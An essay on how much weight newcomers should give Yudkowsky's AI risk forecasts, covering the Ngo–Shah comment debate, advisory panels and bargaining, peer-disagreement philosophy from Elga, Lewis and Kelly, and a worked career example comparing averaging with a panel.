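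Garfinkel listed old claims to rate Yudkowsky's track record. In the comments under *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Ngo and Shah argued at length about how to use such a rating.

### Do the exact probabilities matter?

Ngo first claimed that, for big-picture forecasts, deference mainly helps people decide which ideas to take seriously. Shah thought this was true for researchers, whose job is to have new ideas, but not for anyone who has to make decisions now.

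Ngo replied that very few decisions are both simple enough and close enough for the exact probabilities to matter. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of a claim and ought to be 45% sure. That is a serious forecasting error, but correcting it only halves the estimated value of a grant that depends on the claim, and estimates in a field like alignment are far rougher than that. Another commenter objected that small differences can decide whether a project does good or harm. In nuclear policy, for example, every available strategy might make war more likely or more destructive. Ngo answered that, in alignment at least, altruists should avoid projects whose benefits and harms are so closely matched.

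Shah thought the gaps between advisers were usually much bigger than a factor of two. He and Yudkowsky differed by a factor of thousands on the value of pandemic work. His oddest example was an organization dedicated to fixing Yudkowsky's health problems. Shah guessed from second-hand reports that Yudkowsky thought he could reduce the risk by perhaps 10 percentage points with more energy and better project management, and that everyone else in alignment together could reduce it by at most 0.01 points. On those numbers, Yudkowsky's health is 1,000 times as important as all other alignment work. Shah would have called it 10 to 100 times less important.

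Ngo doubted that Yudkowsky had ever claimed anything so extreme. He also thought Shah was wrong to borrow an adviser's numbers one question at a time, because the answers are connected. The value of Yudkowsky's work depends mainly on whether a few key claims behind it are true. Ngo therefore wanted people to adjust for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then give substantial weight to his worldview as a whole.

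He worked through the health example this way. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of his key claims, and Ngo and every other researcher think they are 10% likely. Someone who gives Yudkowsky no special weight will end up at about 10%. Someone else halves his 90% to correct for overconfidence and then gives him 30% of the weight:

0.3 × (0.9 × 0.5) + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.135 + 0.07 = 0.205

The organization looks about twice as valuable to the second person as to the first, which Ngo considered a small difference. But the result depends heavily on the 10% figure. If the other researchers had thought the claims only 1% likely, the same calculation would give 14.2%, a fourteenfold difference.

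Shah called this a crazy way to work out cost-effectiveness. Suppose one person is 70% sure that the supporters of deworming programs are right and another is 50% sure. By Ngo's method, they disagree about the value of deworming by a factor of only 1.4, however much good it would do if it worked. Shah also pointed out that if supporters are 90% sure an action is good and critics are 10% sure, the two sides can differ about its value by at most a factor of nine. Almost no action could then be ten times better than another that its critics also think is good, so it would be hard to see why anyone compares causes.

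Shah was right about the calculation, because the value of taking advice depends on both the chance that the adviser is correct and what happens if the adviser is correct. Ngo's answer was to stop calculating a combined value.

### A panel that divides the budget

Ngo proposed working out what each worldview recommends and then finding a compromise. Shah restated this as a procedure in which you choose a panel of people to defer to, weight each person by how good they seem, and spend your resources on their recommended policies in proportion to the weights. Ngo accepted the summary with a few changes.

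On this model, an adviser with 1% of the weight directs 1% of the budget, however high they say the stakes are. Yudkowsky's 99.99% estimate would no longer lead a funder to cancel all its spending on pandemics. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) already does something similar by dividing its money among several worldviews that its staff find plausible. The discussion of *The train to crazy town* contrasts this with maximizing expected value across all the worldviews at once, which can lead to very different decisions.

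Shah agreed that the panel was a reasonable model and that most of his calculations didn't apply to it, but he still thought the weights mattered a lot. Cutting an adviser's weight from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of your resources. If a community doubles Yudkowsky's weight from 10% to 20%, it sends 20% of its newcomers to study at MIRI instead of 10%, which leaves fewer people for other programs.

Ngo replied that more money would do little for alignment, because nobody knew how to spend it well. He conceded that moving people around would matter more, but he was most excited about people acting on their own strong worldviews. He gave Yudkowsky's worldview a credence of perhaps 15% or 20%, up from the 10% he had given earlier in the conversation.

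### Decisions that can't be divided

A budget is easy to share, but many decisions are all-or-nothing. Ngo pointed out that if the panel votes on each question separately, the answers may not fit together. Here are three invented advisers with equal weight, advising a nurse:

| Question | Adviser A | Adviser B | Adviser C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resign from the hospital? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
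| Start a full-time degree in machine learning? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Take a full-time job in AI policy? | No | Yes | No | No |

The nurse resigns and then has nothing to do, which none of the advisers wanted. Making each vote consistent with the earlier ones doesn't really solve the problem, because the result then depends on the order of the votes. If the panel votes on the degree and the job first, it rejects both, and the nurse has no reason to resign. If it votes on resigning first, she resigns and the panel has to choose between the degree and the job.

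Bargaining might do better. Adviser A could settle for an evening course and adviser C for part-time hospital work, which would leave a day or two a week for the policy work that adviser B cares about. Ngo expected each adviser to win the points they care about most and give way on the rest. For example, Yudkowsky's delegate in this imaginary parliament might get to choose some of what the most promising new researchers read, but wouldn't get all the pandemic money.

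Ngo admitted that nobody knows how to run such negotiations in general, and that the problem may have no solution. He found it ironic that deciding how far to defer to Yudkowsky seemed to require a theory of ideal bargaining, since Yudkowsky was probably the person he trusted most on bargaining theory.

### What the weights should measure

Ngo wanted an adviser's weight to depend on how well their past recommendations would have worked out for someone in your position. He imagined a version of Ray Kurzweil who correctly predicts that computing power will drive AI progress but believes that nobody can affect the future. This Kurzweil would have an excellent forecasting record but no useful advice. Shah replied that this Kurzweil could safely have a large weight, since he would have no reason to use his votes. Ngo worried that if Kurzweil came to prefer one policy even slightly, he would put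 his full weight behind it.

Shah agreed that good past advice would be the best evidence, if anyone could measure it. He rated three possible bases for a weight by how easy they are to check and how closely they are linked to the future impact of following the adviser. Ngo disagreed with several of the ratings:

| Basis for the weight | Shah: ease of checking | Shah: link to future impact | Ngo |
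|---|---|---|---|
| Stated beliefs | 5/10 | 3/10 | Link of 3/10 for being right about the direction, 2/10 at most for calibration |
| A coherent worldview | 3/10 | 2/10 | Link of 5/10, and fairly easy to check in hindsight |
| Past policy advice | 1/10 | 7/10 | Fairly easy to check |

Ngo rated calibration low partly because top experts are often badly calibrated even when they understand their field very well. People who are good at getting things done also have reasons to sound confident, such as persuading others to work with them. Overconfidence may not make their advice worse. Someone who gives nanotechnology a 50% chance of arriving within a decade and someone who gives it 90% will probably both recommend working on its safety.

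Shah didn't want anyone to choose advisers by Brier score either. His way of checking beliefs was to look at what people had said and ask how reasonable it was, given what others thought at the time. He gave coherence little weight because many popular science books set out coherent theories that are wrong, and because nearly everyone who counts as an expert is already coherent enough. Ngo answered that experts become much less coherent when they leave their usual subject, as machine learning researchers do when they talk about AGI.

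They also disagreed about how easy it is to judge Yudkowsky's past advice. Ngo thought its main effect was that people started technical alignment work much earlier, which was clearly good. Shah agreed the effect was probably positive, but wondered whether Yudkowsky's forceful rhetoric had led people to work on the wrong problems. Benson-Tilsen, who took up decision theory because of Yudkowsky, later came to think it had. Shah seems right that past advice is hard to score. It would be even harder for a newcomer, who would have to know what those researchers would otherwise have done.

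### Ngo's full account

In July 2022 Ngo set out his theory properly, arguing that people who average their advisers' probabilities do so too early, before each adviser has used those probabilities to reach a conclusion.

His example was about applying to MIT. One adviser thinks you will very likely get in but regret going, and another thinks you will almost certainly be rejected but would love it there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first gives you a 90% chance of admission and a 10% chance of being happy if you go, and the second gives 10% and 90%. Both think the chance that you get in and are happy is 9%, so both would tell you not to put much effort into applying. But if you average their answers to each question, you get a 50% chance of admission and a 50% chance of being happy if you go, which multiply to 25%, far higher than either adviser's estimate.

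The pandemic example has the same structure. A funder who adopts Yudkowsky's estimate of the chance of doom and Christiano's view of the value of alignment research may spend heavily on alignment because of a combination of beliefs that neither man holds.

Ngo also wanted to give more credit for novel predictions that got the direction right than for precise calibration. A person who never believes extreme claims will be right nearly all the time, but the few cases they get wrong may matter more than all the others combined. Ngo admitted that people have less evidence about advice than about predictions. An adviser may tell you what to do in a dozen careers, but you will probably try only one.

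One commenter thought Ngo was going in "totally the wrong direction" by treating advisers as black boxes. The commenter wanted to find the particular claims behind each adviser's conclusions and ask where those claims hold. Yudkowsky, for instance, makes few predictions about individual features of AI, but claims that those features can't all turn out the way a solution to alignment would need. A reader can examine this fairly simple claim without adopting his whole outlook. Ngo replied that Christiano and most other alignment researchers claim the opposite, and that people often have to act before they can tell who is right. The commenter answered that people should then accept that one of the claims is wrong and that they don't know which. By the end the two weren't sure they disagreed. Examining an adviser's reasons is clearly better for anyone with the time and knowledge to do it, and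 a panel is useful when a decision can't wait for that.

### Equal weight for everyone who has studied the question

Garfinkel's own fallback was much simpler: an equally weighted average of the views of everyone smart who has studied AI risk. He called it "better, but still far-from-optimal", because people deserve different weights and those who choose to study the risk may tend to overestimate it.

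Selection alone can make specialists more worried than the people who first read about the subject. Suppose 1,000 people read an introduction to it, and half put the risk at 30% and half at 1%. Then 100 of the worried readers and 10 of the unworried ones go on to study it for years. Even if nobody changes their mind, the specialists' average is about 27%, compared with 15.5% for the original readers. Some real specialists are presumably worried because of what they have learned, but a newcomer can't tell from the average how much of it is due to knowledge and how much to selection.

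The method of averaging also matters, because an ordinary average limits the effect of an adviser moving from very confident to nearly certain, while an average of log odds gives that move a lot of influence. If one adviser says 99% and nine say 15%, the ordinary average is about 23%, and it barely changes if the pessimist moves to 99.99%. If the newcomer averages the log odds instead, the same move raises the result from 25% to 35%. The median is 15% either way.

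### Should you split the difference with your peers?

Elga argues that when you and a peer disagree, you should give their conclusion the same weight as your own. Someone counts as your peer on a question if, before thinking about it, you would expect the two of you to be equally likely to be wrong if you disagreed.

Elga imagines you and a friend watching a long series of horse races. You start out thinking you are equally good at seeing who won. Suppose that each time you disagree, you are 70% confident that you are right. After 100 disagreements, you will think that you were right about 70 times and your friend about 30, and conclude that you are the better judge, even though you were never told who won any of the races. Elga thinks this conclusion is absurd, and infers that you weren't entitled to be 70% confident.

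A reader makes the same mistake if they count Yudkowsky's early 50% estimate as an error because AI risk seems low to them, and then trust him less about AI risk.

Elga argues that equal weighting still lets people hold firm opinions on controversial subjects, because they have fewer peers on those subjects than they think. His example is Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she doesn't expect Beth to be as reliable as she is on abortion, and Elga's rule doesn't require her to split the difference.

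The dispute over AI risk also involves many related questions. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about takeoff, about what researchers can learn from experiments and about how training shapes an AI's goals, so neither has to count the other as a peer on the final probability. But this means experienced people will defer mostly to those who already agree with them, as Elga admits. A newcomer with no views on the related questions can't use them to rate anyone and has to rely on outside evidence such as track records.

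### The case for modesty, and the case against

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) goes further, arguing that you should give your own opinion no more weight than that of any equally good judge, and that you should usually adopt whatever the relevant experts believe. Lewis compares people to cheap thermometers. If the thermometers' errors are independent, the average of 100 readings has a typical error a tenth the size of a single reading's.

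Lewis notes that averaging goes wrong if people report opinions they have already averaged. Suppose Adam thinks a tree is 80% likely to be an oak, and Beatrice and Charlie each think 40%. Their average is 53%. But if Beatrice has already met Adam halfway and tells Charlie 60%, Charlie will calculate 60%, because he is counting half of Adam's opinion again. Lewis therefore recommends that people publish their personal credences and mostly keep their all-things-considered ones for their own use. His concern is very close to Ngo's complaint about advisers who defer to each other, although Ngo rejects Lewis's modesty.

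A commenter under the essay simulated people guessing a cow's weight in turn, each averaging their own observation with the crowd's guess so far. Individuals were most accurate when they weighted the crowd's guess at about 78%, but the more everyone deferred, the more slowly the crowd approached the cow's true weight. Lewis accepts that a community needs people who work on their own theories, but he wants them to remember that they are probably wrong.

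He compares successful contrarians to venture capitalists, whose bold guesses are right more often than chance would predict but still usually fail. He thinks that when a good contrarian attacks the consensus, people should become less confident in it without adopting the contrarian's view. In the comments, he credited Yudkowsky's circle with one big win, on AI, and little else.

A newcomer who follows Lewis's rule on AI risk must first decide who the experts are, and the rule offers little help with that. Superforecasters and worried AI experts give such different estimates that the choice of group largely determines the newcomer's own estimate. Lewis advises having little confidence in any answer when a field is this divided.

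In *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, Thomas Kelly (2010) objects that equal weighting ignores what the evidence supports. If two people misread the same evidence and arrive at 80% and 20%, equal weighting makes it reasonable for both to move to 50%, even if the evidence supports only 5%. Kelly thinks people should consider the original evidence as well as the disagreement. This is a serious objection for Christiano or Yudkowsky, who can assess the evidence, but not much use to a reader who can't.

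Modesty also appears to undermine itself, because most philosophers reject Lewis's strong version, so a modest person should apparently give it up. Lewis exempts the principle of modesty from its own advice, and concedes that the exception is inelegant. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, similarly recommends that people give ground on many subjects but not on how to respond to disagreement.

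Yudkowsky argued against modesty in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He thought an outsider could reasonably conclude that the Bank of Japan had chosen a bad monetary policy, provided they had a specific account of what was going wrong there and checked it against events. He asked why modest people don't believe in God, as most of humanity does. If they answer that only certain people's opinions count, they are using their own judgment to choose those people. But in the chapter *Living in an Inadequate World*, he warned that careless readers would find broken institutions wherever they looked. His example was someone who dismisses what physicists say about the Higgs boson, the subject of a bet Yudkowsky himself lost.

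Yudkowsky does defer to some people. He once spent months writing a lesson on sunk costs against the advice of his colleague Anna Salamon, who wanted to improvise one and see what happened. His lesson failed, and he concluded that he should hesitate to disagree with her once she had heard his reasons. He treats Bostrom similarly. He noted that an outsider comparing his visible record with Salamon's at the time would have backed him. Seeing who was right in past disagreements, after both people had heard each other's reasons, is probably better evidence than a general reputation, but newcomers have seldom had such disagreements with the advisers they are choosing between.

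### One newcomer, two rules

Leila is an invented biology graduate who can work on preventing pandemics, on alignment research or on AI regulation. She has three advisers:

| Adviser | Starting weight | Chance of AI doom | First choice for Leila | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 30% | 99% | Regulation | Pandemics | Alignment |
| Gradualist | 35% | 8% | Alignment | Regulation | Pandemics |
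| Sceptic | 35% | 2% | Pandemics | Regulation | Alignment |

If she averages their probabilities, she gets a 33% chance of AI doom. She makes her own guesses about the rest. She puts the chance of extinction from a pandemic at 2%, and thinks a career in that field would remove ten times as large a share of the risk as a career in alignment would, because people know more about what works. She thinks regulation would do half as much as alignment research. Work on either danger only pays off if the other doesn't kill everyone. If *p* is the chance of AI doom and *s* is the share of it that her alignment career would remove, the two main options are worth:

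Alignment: *s* × *p* × 0.98

Pandemics: 10*s* × 0.02 × (1 − *p*)

At 33%, alignment is worth more than twice as much as pandemics. The two are equal when *p* is about 17%, which happens when the pessimist's weight is about 13%.

Now suppose she uses a panel. Each adviser rates their first choice at 10, their second at 7 and their last at 0. If they can't agree, she will draw one adviser's first choice at random, with chances equal to their weights. The gradualist and the sceptic can each expect 0.35 × 10 + 0.30 × 7, or 5.6, from the draw. Both would rather have the certain 7 from regulation, so everyone agrees on it.

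| What changes | Averaging probabilities | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33%, so alignment | Regulation |
| Pessimist's weight falls to 15% | 19%, so alignment | Regulation |
| Pessimist's weight falls to 10% | 14%, so pandemics | Regulation |
| Leila corrects the pessimist's 99% to 50% and keeps the weight at 30% | 18%, so alignment | Regulation |
| Gradualist's weight rises to 60% and the sceptic's falls to 10% | 35%, so alignment | No deal, and a 60% chance of alignment |

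When the pessimist's weight changes, the other two advisers share the difference equally. Under averaging, only the pessimist's record can change Leila's career, and only if it is bad enough to push his weight below 13%. She ends up in alignment research largely because of him, though he thinks it is the worst of the three options. On the panel, his weight makes no difference, since the other two would compromise on regulation even if she dropped him. The gradualist's record does matter there, because with 60% of the weight he does better by refusing that compromise.

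The panel's stability depends on a good compromise being available. If the gradualist and the sceptic rated regulation at only 4, they would prefer the draw, and Leila's chance of going into regulation would then equal the pessimist's weight. Shah's point about resources still applies. If Leila gives away $5,000 a year in proportion to the weights, cutting the pessimist from 30% to 10% moves $1,000 to the causes the others favor.

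Under averaging, the pessimist's record would change her career if it lowered his weight from 30% to 13%. As a rough conversion, she could treat his weight as a probability and update its odds, in which case that drop takes evidence of about 3 to 1 against him. The olympiad bet, at about 1.07 to 1, is far too weak to matter in either direction. If his record were like Yudkowsky's, and the failed nanotechnology forecast and the plan to build transhuman AI came from the same mistake, the two together would count about 5 to 1 against him, which is enough to move her into pandemic prevention. But if she also credits him with one central belief that turned out right, such as seeing early that alignment deserved serious work, the evidence against him drops to about 2.8 to 1, and she stays in alignment research.
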